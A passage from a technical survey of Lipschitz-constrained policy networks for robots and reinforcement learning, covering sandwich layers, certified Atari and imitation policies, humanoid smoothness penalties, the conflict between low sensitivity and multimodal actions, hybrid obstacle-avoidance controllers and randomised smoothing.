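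Even with orthogonal layers, a ReLU network cannot represent every function that its Lipschitz bound allows. The function $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but its two layers each have norm $\sqrt2$. If each norm is limited to 1, the steepest multiple of $|x|$ that this network can produce is $|x|/2$.

The sandwich layer limits the weights on both sides of the activation together:

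$$g(x) = \sqrt2\, A^\top \Psi\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\, \Psi^{-1} B x + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I,$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. When the input changes, each ReLU passes on some fraction of its own change, between 0 and 1. If the diagonal matrix $J$ holds these fractions, $\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}$ cancel and the layer multiplies the change by $2A^\top J B$. For a single unit with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this factor is at most $2|\alpha\beta| \le \alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. A matrix version of the same inequality covers the whole layer.

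With two units, $A = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, $B = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and $\Psi = I$, the sandwich layer computes $|x|$. Its certified constant is 1, although the product of the norms of its input and output weights is 2. According to Barbara and colleagues, networks made of these layers include every network that meets the LipSDP bound for a chosen constant.

Skip connections can also have a fixed constant. Among the designs that Brau and colleagues list is the layer

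$$x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x + b),$$

which has a constant of at most 1 with the skip connection included. For $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$ it computes $-|x|$. Adding the constants of its two terms would give 3.

### Pendulum and Pong

Barbara and colleagues first trained policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright with a torque of at most 1 newton-metre in either direction. The best policy for this task switches the torque abruptly from one direction to the other. A sandwich network with its Lipschitz constant limited to 4 smoothed the switch and earned almost the same average reward as an ordinary network (−157 compared with −153). The limited policy could also hold the pendulum upright with either a 0.1-second delay in the measurements or a small attack on them, but the ordinary policy could not. Lowering the limit to 3 made performance worse.

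They then trained policies to play the video game Pong from images. Scores range from −21 to 21, and each number below is an average over four training runs. The last column gives the largest sensitivity that a gradient search found in the networks whose sensitivity was limited to 20.

| Layer | Score, limit 10 | Score, limit 20 | Score, limit 60 | Score, limit 100 | Sensitivity found, limit 20 |
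|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | −19.4 | −18.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| AOL | −16.9 | −9.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Cayley | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 16.6 |
| Sandwich | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

An ordinary convolutional network scored 20.1, and the search found a sensitivity of 738. The sandwich policy with a limit of 10 therefore played about as well with a constant at least 70 times smaller. It was also harder to beat by altering the image. The smallest successful attack found had an average Euclidean length of 19.5 for the ordinary network and more than 200 for the sandwich network.

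Barbara and colleagues conclude that spectral normalisation is too conservative because it allows only very smooth policies, none of which play well. This fits the results at a limit of 20 but can't fully explain those at a limit of 60. There, the spectrally normalised network still scored only 1.2, even though its measured sensitivity was 24.7, twice that of the sandwich network limited to 20. Spectrally normalised networks also learned very slowly, so longer training might narrow the gap.

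A tight bound isn't enough either. At a limit of 10, the Cayley network's measured sensitivity reached 90% of the limit and the sandwich network's reached 69%, but the sandwich network scored higher and withstood larger attacks.

### Certified choices in video games

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built SortRL for policies that choose from a list of actions, such as the buttons in a video game. Each unit adds a learned vector $b$ to its input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum with the fixed weights

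$$w_i = (1-\rho)\,\rho^{\,i-1}, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1.$$

If no entry of the input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no entry of the sorted list does either. The weights are never negative and sum to at most 1, so the unit's output also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The whole network therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 when a change is measured by its largest entry. By the classifier formula, the chosen action stays the same within a radius of half the gap between the two highest scores.

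SortRL learns by copying an ordinary trained policy on recorded states, with an extra loss term that widens the gap between its two highest action scores. In the game RoadRunner, it scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 5/255. The policy it copied scored 43,390 without an attack and zero when pixels could change by up to 1/255. Over four Atari games, SortRL certified between 99.69% and 100% of its choices against every image change of up to 1/255. Nie and colleagues prove that performance cannot fall if the certificate holds in every state, but at 99.69%, about one choice in 320 has no certificate.

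These policies can work with a Lipschitz constant of 1 because their choices depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 also divides its constant by 100 but leaves every choice the same. A continuous robot command has a fixed scale, so it can't be rescaled this way. If two demonstrated observations are 0.1 apart and their commands differ by 0.3, any policy that reproduces both commands has a constant of at least 3.

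### A reward certificate for imitation

Wu and colleagues apply a global Lipschitz limit to behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Their network rescales each layer's weights so that the layer's Lipschitz constant in the infinity norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, equals a trainable number. A term in the loss pushes the product of these numbers down towards a target. Training may not reach the target, but the final product is still a valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

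They turn the bound into a limit on lost reward. Suppose a deterministic policy has constant $L$ and its observations are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. Its total discounted reward then falls by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r + \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}\, L_P}{1-\gamma}\right) L\,\varepsilon.$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $L_r$ bounds how fast the reward changes with the state and action. $L_P$ bounds how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the state and action, measured in total variation.

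The assumption that $L_P$ is finite fails in a deterministic simulator. If a slightly different action leads to a slightly different next state, the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is 1, however close the two states are. Three of the four test tasks run in MuJoCo, whose dynamics are deterministic, so the certificate does not bound the lost reward for those tasks.

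The fourth task is CartPole, where the policy balances a pole by choosing at random between two actions, with probabilities that depend on the observation. This task needs no assumption about $L_P$. But with a target constant of 10 and observation errors of up to 0.1, the bound on total variation is 2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the certificate rules out the loss of all reward only if the constant is below 0.05.

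The limit made the policies more robust in practice. The table shows average rewards without noise and under the most damaging of three kinds of noise. Observation errors were at most 0.03 in the first three tasks.

| Task | Target constant | Ordinary, no noise | Limited, no noise | Ordinary, worst noise | Limited, worst noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
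| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The improvement was largest for the simulated humanoid, but the limited policy still lost a third of its reward there under the worst noise. On Hopper it lost two thirds. Results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of more than 1,500 on Walker2D.

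### Gradient penalties on humanoid robots

Policies trained in simulation often make a real humanoid shake, because they respond to small changes in sensor readings with large changes in action. Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) reduce this with a penalty during training. *DAMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, uses the penalty in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\big\|^2,$$

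where $s$ is the robot's state and the average runs over states and actions from its own trials. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ to a mean action with Jacobian $J$, the penalty equals the average of $\|J\|_F^2/\sigma^2$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Minimising it flattens the mean action.

Despite the method's name, the penalty does not constrain the Lipschitz constant, because it averages the squared slope over training states, while the constant is the largest slope anywhere. Suppose two policies each have a single input and output. The first has a slope of 2 everywhere, and the second has a slope of 0.1 in 99.9% of states and 50 in the rest. The average squared slope is 4 for the first and about 2.5 for the second, so the penalty is lower for the second policy even though its constant is 25 times larger. The penalty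 also does not cover states that never occur in training, such as those produced by a sensor fault. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) instead normalises every weight matrix of the policy network, which does bound the constant.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, derive the limit from a physical requirement, the greatest stiffness that the robot may show when something pushes it. Their policy outputs target joint angles 50 times a second, and a simple controller pulls each joint towards its target with gain $K_p$. When an outside force turns a joint, the policy detects the new angle and moves the target. The joints' effective stiffness is therefore

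$$K_{\mathrm{eq}} = K_p\,(I - \alpha J),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the policy's output with respect to the joint angles and $\alpha$ converts that output into an angle. Take a single joint with a gain of 100 newton-metres per radian. If the policy ignores the angle, the stiffness is 100. If the target follows the joint half of the way, it is 50, and if the target moves equally far in the opposite direction, it is 150.

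An ordinary Lipschitz limit doesn't distinguish a stiffness of 50 from one of 150, because the policy is equally sensitive in both cases. Tightening the limit to zero leaves the joint at the controller's own stiffness of 100. To make the joint softer than that, the policy has to be sensitive in the right direction. A robot with a small Lipschitz constant may therefore still be stiff when it hits a person.

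He and Nakamura choose a maximum stiffness for the hand or the centre of mass, separately in each direction. They convert it through the robot's geometry into a joint stiffness limit $K_{\max} = MM^\top$ and penalise the policy wherever

$$\big\|M^{-1} K_p (I - \alpha J)\big\| > 1.$$

As printed, this condition has a scaling error. For one joint it caps the stiffness at $\sqrt{K_{\max}}$, so a limit of 100 becomes 10.

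The penalty makes stiffness adjustable but doesn't enforce the specified limit. When a 40-newton force pressed down on the robot's hand in simulation, the measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre with a hand limit of 1,000, but about 400 with a limit of 200. The penalty also covers only the response to joint angles, not joint velocities or other inputs.

On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, He and Nakamura tied a 2.5 kg weight to the right hand and dropped it. With direction-dependent Lipschitz limits, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy without a Lipschitz penalty, and its vertical oscillation had about a tenth of the high-frequency energy. When the robot stepped on a foam pad, the root-mean-square gyroscope reading was 0.247, compared with 0.472. The robot was steadier in both tests, but the tables give single values without a spread. The baseline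 policy was unusually prone to shaking because its training left out the usual penalty on jerky actions and cut other smoothing terms to a tenth. The hardware tables don't include the ordinary scalar penalty, so it's unclear whether the direction-dependent limits were responsible for the improvement.

In simulated walking, the scalar penalty achieved most of the energy reduction. With a limit of 2.0, it lowered the energy measure from 7.58 to 5.09, while the three direction-dependent versions lowered it to between 4.77 and 4.99. He and Nakamura also report that the robot became unstable when they lowered the scalar limit further. A balancing robot has to respond to its sensors, so it needs some minimum sensitivity to stay upright.

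The effect of a penalty also depends on how it chooses pairs of similar states. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, argue that adding artificial noise to a state produces states that the robot would never reach. Their method penalises differences between the actions for states that could follow the same previous state. In a simulated test on Hopper, fine-tuning with this term alone reduced a measure of rapid oscillation from 0.857 to 0.712, and the average reward rose from 3,330 to 3,478. The method is a sensible way to reduce jitter, but it wouldn't protect a robot against a loose camera if the camera never shifted in training, because no pair of states in the penalty would differ by a camera shift.

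### What certification costs for image classifiers

Layers with limited sensitivity are most developed for image classifiers, and Brau and colleagues review this work in their October 2026 tutorial. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certificate of a given radius, still depends heavily on training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, doubling the training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%. Adding images generated by diffusion models has raised it by up to 8%.

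Robustness takes a lot of data and computation to achieve, even without a proof. The best CIFAR-10 result the tutorial gives is 74% accuracy under attack, from a model trained on 300 million generated images with more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Extrapolation suggests that reaching the method's estimated ceiling of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations. Robot demonstrations are much harder to produce than small images, so more data alone is unlikely to make policies robust.

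Limited layers also make training slower, because each step has to construct the limited weights and differentiate through that construction. Many designs avoid extra computation at run time by storing the finished weights, although Kwak and Hwang count it as a drawback of such networks. Some convolutional layers still need a Fourier transform and its inverse on every pass.

The software can also compute the bound incorrectly. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier for handwritten digits that certified 98.42% of test images at a radius where attacks changed the answer for an even larger share. Gram iteration, a newer alternative to power iteration, approaches a layer's norm from above, so its bound is valid no matter when it stops.

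Two gaps in the theory matter for robots. According to the tutorial, no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Replacements for standard attention, such as attention based on cosine similarity, have so far served mainly to stabilise training. Some Lipschitz-limited networks can provably approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant when the output is a single number, but it is unknown whether this holds for an action chunk of 70 numbers.

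### Limited networks inside a sampler

Every policy in this section computes its action, or the distribution from which it draws one, in a single pass, and none uses diffusion or flow matching. The closest results for samplers are Eguchi's spectrally normalised flow and the contraction penalty of Abyaneh and colleagues, but neither gives a proven bound for a robot policy. The set-based training of Huang, Zhang and colleagues also adds a penalty, but to a one-step policy without random noise.

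In principle, an engineer could build a flow policy's velocity network from sandwich layers. If the network has $\ell_x = 1$ and takes ten sampling steps, then $L_z \le 1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ and $L_o \le 1.6\,\ell_o$. But even for a single demonstrated action, the ideal velocity has a Lipschitz constant in $x$ of $1/(1-t)$, which reaches 10 at the last step, so such a network can't represent it.

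It works better to limit a network $h(x,t,o)$ that predicts the finished action, and to compute the velocity as $(h - x)/(1-t)$. Each sampling step then becomes a weighted average:

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - w_k)\,x_k + w_k\,h(x_k, t_k, o), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{K-k}.$$

If $h$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in $x$, no step can increase the distance between two runs with the same observation, so $L_z \le 1$. If the observations differ, each step adds at most $w_k$ times the resulting change in $h$ to that distance. These weights sum to 2.93 over ten steps, so $L_o$ is at most 2.93 times the constant of $h$ in the observation. Using only the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the velocity, which is at most $2/(1-t)$, would give bounds of 66 for $L_z$ and 32.5 times the constant of $h$ in the observation for $L_o$. Bounding $h$ directly is tighter because it accounts for the cancellation between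 $x$ and the network's correction.

This bound would hold for any trained weights, but only if every part of $h$, including the image encoder, has a known Lipschitz constant. In a VLA model, that encoder is usually a large pretrained transformer with standard attention. The limit on $h$ also restricts what the policy can learn. In the earlier example with demonstrated actions of −1 and +1, the ideal prediction needs a slope greater than 1 at the midpoint to separate the samples into two groups, and a network whose slope is limited to 1 can't reproduce it.

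## Why low sensitivity can conflict with having several ways to act

A robot passing a post can go left or right, but not straight ahead. A policy that uses both routes must map some noise vectors to the left route and others to the right. Soh and Lim prove that such a policy sometimes steers into the post, and that the minimum rate at which this happens rises as the action becomes less sensitive to the noise. Their theorem concerns $L_z$, while a certificate against camera shifts needs $L_o$. The two constants are linked when the camera image influences which side the robot chooses.

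### Why some noise leads into the post

The proof makes four assumptions. First, the set of noise vectors is connected, so a continuous path joins any two of them. Second, for a fixed state, the action changes continuously with the noise. Third, the valid actions form at least two separate modes with invalid actions between them. Fourth, the policy reaches at least two of these modes.

Suppose one noise vector makes the robot pass the post on the left and another makes it pass on the right. As the noise moves gradually from the first vector to the second, the action also moves gradually from left to right. The action can't jump over the post, so some vector in between gives an action that hits it. By continuity, all sufficiently close vectors also give actions that hit the post, and Gaussian noise has a positive probability of landing among them. The proof doesn't depend on the amount of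 training data or the size of the network. It holds even if the policy knows the true state of the world, so a better camera wouldn't help.

Ordinary flow and diffusion samplers meet the first two assumptions. The assumption of separate modes is easier to dispute. If an action is a single small joint movement, the valid actions often form one group, because inching forward is harmless while the post is a metre away. Soh and Lim reply that the valid actions separate again over longer chunks, where passing left and passing right are different paths. Even when the in-between actions are safe, they may lead to a dead end in front of the post, so the robot fails its task instead of colliding.

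### How often it happens

A positive probability could still be negligible, so Soh and Lim also prove a lower limit on it. They assume that the modes are at least $2W$ apart and that every action outside a mode but within $W$ of it is invalid. If the post covers offsets within 50 mm of the centre, $W$ is 50 mm. The probability $H$ of an invalid action then satisfies

$$H \;\ge\; \sum_i \Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + W/L_z\big) - p_i\Big] - q,$$

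where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If $L_z$ holds only on a ball of noise vectors, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing a vector inside the ball that leads to mode $i$, and $q$ is the probability of drawing one outside the ball.

The case of two equally likely modes shows where this comes from. If we ignore $q$ and give each mode probability $p$, then $H = 1 - 2p$. We can enlarge the set of noise vectors that lead right by adding every vector less than $W/L_z$ away from it. Each added vector gives an action less than $W$ away from a right-hand action, so it can't reach the left-hand mode and must give an invalid action. Enlarging the left-hand set in the same way gives a second set that doesn't overlap the first.

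The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that enlarging a set of probability $p$ by a distance $r$ gives a set of probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r)$. The two enlarged sets have a total probability of at most 1, so $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + W/L_z) \le 1/2$. Hence $p \le \Phi(-W/L_z)$, and

$$H \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi(W/L_z) - 1.$$

With $W$ = 50 mm and an $L_z$ of 0.5 m per unit of noise, at least 8% of the actions are invalid. Raising $L_z$ to 5 m per unit lowers this minimum to 0.8%. Reducing it to one invalid action in a million requires an $L_z$ of about 40,000 m per unit.

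No tighter limit holds for every policy, because a simple ramp attains this one. If the action is $L_z z$, cut off at 100 mm on either side, the robot hits the post exactly when $|z| < W/L_z$. The limit is the same whether the policy draws one random number or 70, so a longer noise vector doesn't help. If $L_z$ holds only on a ball containing 99.9% of the draws, the tail term lowers the limit by 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the whole 0.08% limit for an $L_z$ of 50 m per unit.

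The theorem sets a minimum share of invalid actions for the sampler from the end of the previous section, whose limited network guarantees $L_z \le 1$. Suppose its two demonstrated actions are −1 and +1, everything between −0.5 and 0.5 is invalid, and the sampler uses both sides equally often. Then at least 38% of its actions are invalid.

### Tests on generative models

Soh and Lim adapted their argument from work on image generators. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues used the same inequality in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) to show that a generator needs a large Lipschitz constant to reproduce separate modes. To exactly produce an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $D$ apart, it needs a constant of at least $\sigma e^{D^2/8\sigma^2}$. One of their tests used $\sigma = 1$ and $D = 20$, which requires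 a constant of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

No trained network came near that value, and the models failed in different ways. A variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN) both made each sample in one pass. The autoencoder put many samples between the modes, while the GAN put few there but missed parts of the distribution. When spectral normalisation held the GAN's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, its samples concentrated on a single mode.

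A diffusion model kept the modes apart even though its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this is because the sampler applies the network many times, which can make the whole sampler much steeper than the network. For ten steps with $\ell_x = 5$, the Grönwall bound allows an $L_z$ of up to 57.7. Multiple steps make a large $L_z$ easier to reach, but the theorem still applies to diffusion policies because it concerns $L_z$ for the whole sampler.

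Soh and Lim tested flow and diffusion models on two-dimensional actions. The valid actions formed parallel strips with forbidden gaps between them, and every training example was valid. They drew a million samples from each trained model and estimated its steepness at 2,048 noise vectors. The share of invalid samples rose roughly in line with the number of strips, and also with the ratio of $W$ to the estimated Lipschitz constant.

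Both trends are consistent with the theorem, but the test doesn't check the limit, because sampled slopes can miss the steepest region. The count of invalid actions also includes samples beyond the outermost strips, which may come from ordinary inaccuracy. The theorem alone doesn't predict growth in proportion to the number of modes. When $W/L_z$ is small, going from two equally likely modes to ten raises the limit only about 2.2 times. The faster growth is probably due to the layout of the test, where each extra strip in the row adds a gap to cross.

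### From the noise to the observation

The theorem fixes the state and varies only the noise, so by itself it does not bound $L_o$. A policy can choose its side from the noise alone, using the same rule for every image. Such a policy has a large $L_z$ and few invalid actions, and its choice of side adds nothing to $L_o$.

Demonstrators usually have reasons for their choices, however. Suppose that they tend to pass on the side with more room, and that the policy judges this from the post's apparent position $o$ in millimetres. A simple model is

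$$a = g(z - c\,o),$$

where $g$ is the ramp from before and $c$ sets how strongly the observation affects the choice. Changing $o$ by 1 has the same effect as changing $z$ by $-c$, so

$$L_o = c\,L_z.$$

With $c = 0.01$ per millimetre, a 1 mm shift changes the probability of going right by only about 0.4 percentage points. The table gives the invalid rate when both sides are equally likely, and the shift at which the shared-noise bound stops giving any limit on collisions. Most actions clear the post by 50 mm, so this happens when $L_o$ times the shift reaches 50 mm.

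| $L_z$ (metres per unit of noise) | $L_o$ (mm per mm of shift) | Invalid actions | Shift at which the bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 20% | 25 mm |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8% | 10 mm |
| 5 | 50 | 0.8% | 1 mm |
| 50 | 500 | 0.08% | 0.1 mm |

A policy of this form that rarely hits the post has to be very sensitive to camera movement near the switch. Cutting the invalid rate tenfold also cuts the certifiable shift tenfold. With an $L_o$ of 2 mm per millimetre, which was comfortable for the gripper and the drawer, a fifth of the actions are invalid even when the camera doesn't move.

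The policies at the bottom of the table aren't fragile in practice. With an $L_z$ of 5 m per unit, a 1 mm shift leaves the true invalid rate at about 0.8%, because it only changes which few draws land on the ramp. The bound can't establish this, because it limits the invalid rate to 1.5% for a shift of 0.9 mm but allows any rate up to 100% at 1 mm.

A weaker form of the conflict doesn't depend on this model. With the noise fixed, a robot may go left of the post for one observation and right for another. As the observation moves steadily from the first to the second, with the post still in the way, the action has to cross a gap of width $2W$, so it is invalid over a stretch of observations at least $2W/L_o$ long. If the post is 100 mm wide and the two observations are 20 mm apart, the policy needs an $L_o$ of at least 5 mm per millimetre to switch sides at all. To hit the post over no more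 than 1% of those 20 mm, it needs an $L_o$ of at least 500. The argument also applies to policies that use no noise.

For some tasks, no continuous choice of path exists. Farber (2001), in *Topological complexity of motion planning*, proves that a planner's path from a start to a goal can depend continuously on both only if the space of possible positions is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A floor with a post in it is not contractible, because a loop around the post can't shrink to a point.

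Farber measures the difficulty by the smallest number of continuous rules that together cover every pair of start and goal. A circular corridor needs two. Taking the shorter way round works except when start and goal are exactly opposite, where a tiny change reverses the direction. Always going anticlockwise works for opposite points but fails where start and goal coincide. A floor with one round post also needs two rules. Even without obstacles, a planar arm with $n$ joints that turn freely needs $n + 1$.

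Farber's theorem covers every possible pair of start and goal positions, but a robot with a fixed job may need only a small subset. If it always starts on one side of the room and finishes on the other, it can follow a single continuous rule, such as passing the post on the right.

### Contact tasks

Gripping a mug or inserting a peg poses a different problem. The valid actions may form a single group, but a very thin one. Soh and Lim model them as a tube of radius $\delta$ around a $k$-dimensional surface in a $d$-dimensional space of actions. For small $\delta$, the volume of the tube is at most proportional to $\delta^{d-k}$, and the probability of a valid action can't exceed that volume times the highest probability density inside it:

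$$1 - H \;\le\; C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max}.$$

In the mug example, an action has seven coordinates, but the valid grasps vary in only two ways, the angle around the mug and the height, so the exponent is 7 − 2 = 5. Halving the tolerance therefore divides the tube's volume by 2⁵ = 32, and the policy needs 32 times the density to keep the same ceiling on its success rate.

A policy can reach a high density by squeezing nearby noise vectors together or by folding the noise so that several separate regions produce the same actions. If it does neither, it produces invalid actions. An exact flow never gives two noise vectors the same action, so it can't fold and has to squeeze. It can spread the squeezing over many sampling steps. If each step may squeeze by up to a fixed factor, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. When Soh and Lim trained flow and diffusion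 models on the mug grasps, tightening the tolerance sharply increased the rate of invalid actions. With more sampling steps, each step squeezed less.

This barrier conflicts with a small $\ell_x$, not with a small $L_z$. Squeezing makes the action less sensitive to the noise, and a policy with $L_z = 0$ can meet any tolerance. Suppose one unit of noise corresponds to 100 mm, and 95% of draws must land within 0.1 mm of the correct value in one direction. The sampler then has to shrink the spread about 2,000-fold. With ten Euler steps, this requires an $\ell_x$ of at least 5.3. A bound that uses only that constant allows differences in the noise to grow about 70-fold, even though they shrink.

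Soh and Lim take the results of Pan and colleagues as support for this account, because generative policies had their clearest advantage on tasks that need precision. The Tool-Hang results weaken that support. The flow policy succeeded 80% of the time with random noise and 78% with the noise fixed at zero. Fixing the noise removes the spread in the policy's actions for a given observation, so if that spread were causing many of the failures, the success rate should have risen.

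### Choosing the side first

A policy can avoid the topological argument by making a discrete choice before it generates the motion. It picks $b$ = left or right, then passes the noise to a smooth controller for that side. The random input then has two parts with no continuous path between them, so each controller can have small Lipschitz constants without ever producing an invalid action.

Soh and Lim recommend such hybrid designs. They cite one robot policy that uses a mixture of expert networks and another that generates discrete plan steps together with continuous motion. Both performed better than the designs they built on, which Soh and Lim treat as suggestive evidence. They concede that a hybrid shifts the difficulty to the component that makes the choice.

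Control engineers have used this design for obstacle avoidance. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) steer a point-shaped robot to a target among ellipsoidal obstacles. Any continuous rule based only on the robot's position would leave it stuck from some starting points, so their controller adds a variable with three values. At one value the robot heads towards the target, and at the other two it slides around the obstacle towards one of two auxiliary points. They prove that the robot reaches the target from every valid starting point without a collision, assuming that the controller knows the obstacles and that the robot moves exactly as commanded.

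The controller has to remember its choice. If a policy picks a side at random at every query, the robot may alternate between left and right until it hits the post. Block and colleagues note that human demonstrators use their own past actions to commit to a side. Berkane and colleagues use hysteresis, where the threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back. For example, the robot might switch from left to right only when it is more than 20 mm right of centre, and switch back only when it is more than 20 mm left. A jitter of 1 mm then can't cause repeated switching. In *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019), the same three researchers credit the hysteresis region with preventing such chattering.

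Hysteresis doesn't make the first choice of side continuous. One design in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) has a smooth control input, which avoids a jolt when the mode switches, but two almost identical first readings can still send a robot to opposite sides of an obstacle.

### What a switch does to the certificate

If the policy chooses a side by comparing the observation to a threshold, its overall $L_o$ is infinite, like that of the earlier two-valued policy. A single Lipschitz constant therefore can't certify a hybrid policy, but separate constants for its controllers can.

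Let $A_b$ be the action of controller $b$ before a shift of size $\delta$, and let $L_b$ be that controller's constant in the observation. Suppose that the choice of side uses separate randomness from the noise $z$. Whichever side the policy picks after the shift, the action comes from one of the controllers, so

$$P(A' \in U) \;\le\; \max_b\, P\big(\mathrm{dist}(A_b, U) \le L_b\,\delta\big).$$

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the Lipschitz constant of the choice between controllers. If each controller clears the post by 50 mm and has a constant of 2 mm per millimetre of camera shift, every shift below 25 mm is safe, even if it changes which controller is chosen. The continuous policy with the same constant hit the post 20% of the time with no camera shift.

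This works only when both sides are safe. If a person is standing on the left, the robot has to go right, and the certificate has to cover the choice of side as well. The margin formula for classifiers applies to this choice, but the radius it gives shrinks to zero at the threshold. To certify every observation, the designer has to place the threshold where both controllers are safe, or have the robot stop when the margin is too small.

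### Dropping a mode

The simplest way to avoid the post is to pass it on the same side every time. A robot needs only one good action, whereas an image generator has to reproduce the variety in its data. With one mode, the topological argument no longer applies, and both constants can be small. But the robot then has no alternative when something blocks its usual side.

If a smooth policy passes on one side only rarely, it still collides often relative to the number of passes on that side. Suppose that $L_z$ is 0.5 m per unit and the policy goes left in just 1% of draws. At least another 0.7% of draws then hit the post, which is about seven collisions for every ten passes on the left.

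Many policies may use only one mode for each observation, as Pan and colleagues found on three benchmark tasks. Soh and Lim's evidence for their mechanism comes from synthetic actions, so it is unknown how many real robot failures the mechanism explains. A policy with one action per observation avoids the limit involving $L_z$, but it still needs a large $L_o$ wherever it switches sides.

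## Certifying a policy by adding noise to its inputs

Randomised smoothing gives any policy a Lipschitz bound without analysing its weights. The robot makes many noisy copies of its observation, runs the policy on each and averages the resulting actions. The average changes gradually with the observation even where the policy itself jumps, and the bound on the average's slope depends only on the amount of noise and the range of the actions.

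### Why the average has a limited slope

With the latent noise $z$ held fixed, the smoothed policy is

$$\bar\pi(z,o) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\pi(z,\, o+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Take one coordinate of the action and suppose it always lies between 0 and $R$. A change in the observation moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies but leaves the network as it was. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives the slope of the average in any unit direction $u$:

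$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(z,o+\varepsilon)\,\langle u, \varepsilon\rangle\big].$$

The network itself needs no derivative. The component $\langle u, \varepsilon\rangle$ is an ordinary Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expression is largest if the policy outputs $R$ whenever that number is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The positive part of such a number averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the slope is at most

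$$\frac{R}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{R}{\sigma}.$$

The toy policy that passes the post 100 mm to one side or the other reaches this limit. Its $L_o$ is infinite, but after smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ its output changes by at most 0.8 metres per unit change in the sensor reading. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to a game-playing agent's total reward and states a constant twice as large, though a later step in its proof implies the smaller one.

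### The number of pixels

The noise level $\sigma$ applies to each pixel value, but the slope bound depends on the Euclidean length of the change in the whole image. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 values. If each lies between 0 and 1 and changes by 1/255, the change has length $\sqrt{21{,}168}/255 \approx 0.57$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an action range of $R$ = 0.2 m, the bound on the action change is 0.46 m, more than twice that range.

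For an input change this large, a sharper formula, $R\,[2\Phi(\delta/2\sigma) - 1]$, is no more useful, because it limits the action change to 199 mm out of a possible 200 mm. Reducing the slope bound to 10 mm would take a $\sigma$ of about 4.6 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is too much noise for any policy to extract anything from the image.

Figueiredo and colleagues give the general rule that a guarantee for changes up to Euclidean length $r$ covers changes of only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$ in each of $d$ input values. Smoothing therefore suits policies with few input values. If seven joint angles are each wrong by at most 0.01 radians, the error has length at most 0.026, and the bound is 21 mm with the same $\sigma$ and $R$.

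A shifted camera is harder to certify against than a faint change in every pixel, because the values along edges change a lot. If 5% of the 21,168 values change by 0.1, the change has length 3.3. Adding noise to the camera's six position and orientation coordinates instead would make the measured size of the shift independent of the number of pixels. But the robot can't photograph the scene from a hundred random positions before every action, so it would need a model that generates those views from one image.

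### Averaging over two routes

If we average the toy policy's action over the latent noise as well as the added noise, the robot goes straight into the post at $o = 0$, as it did with the mean action before.

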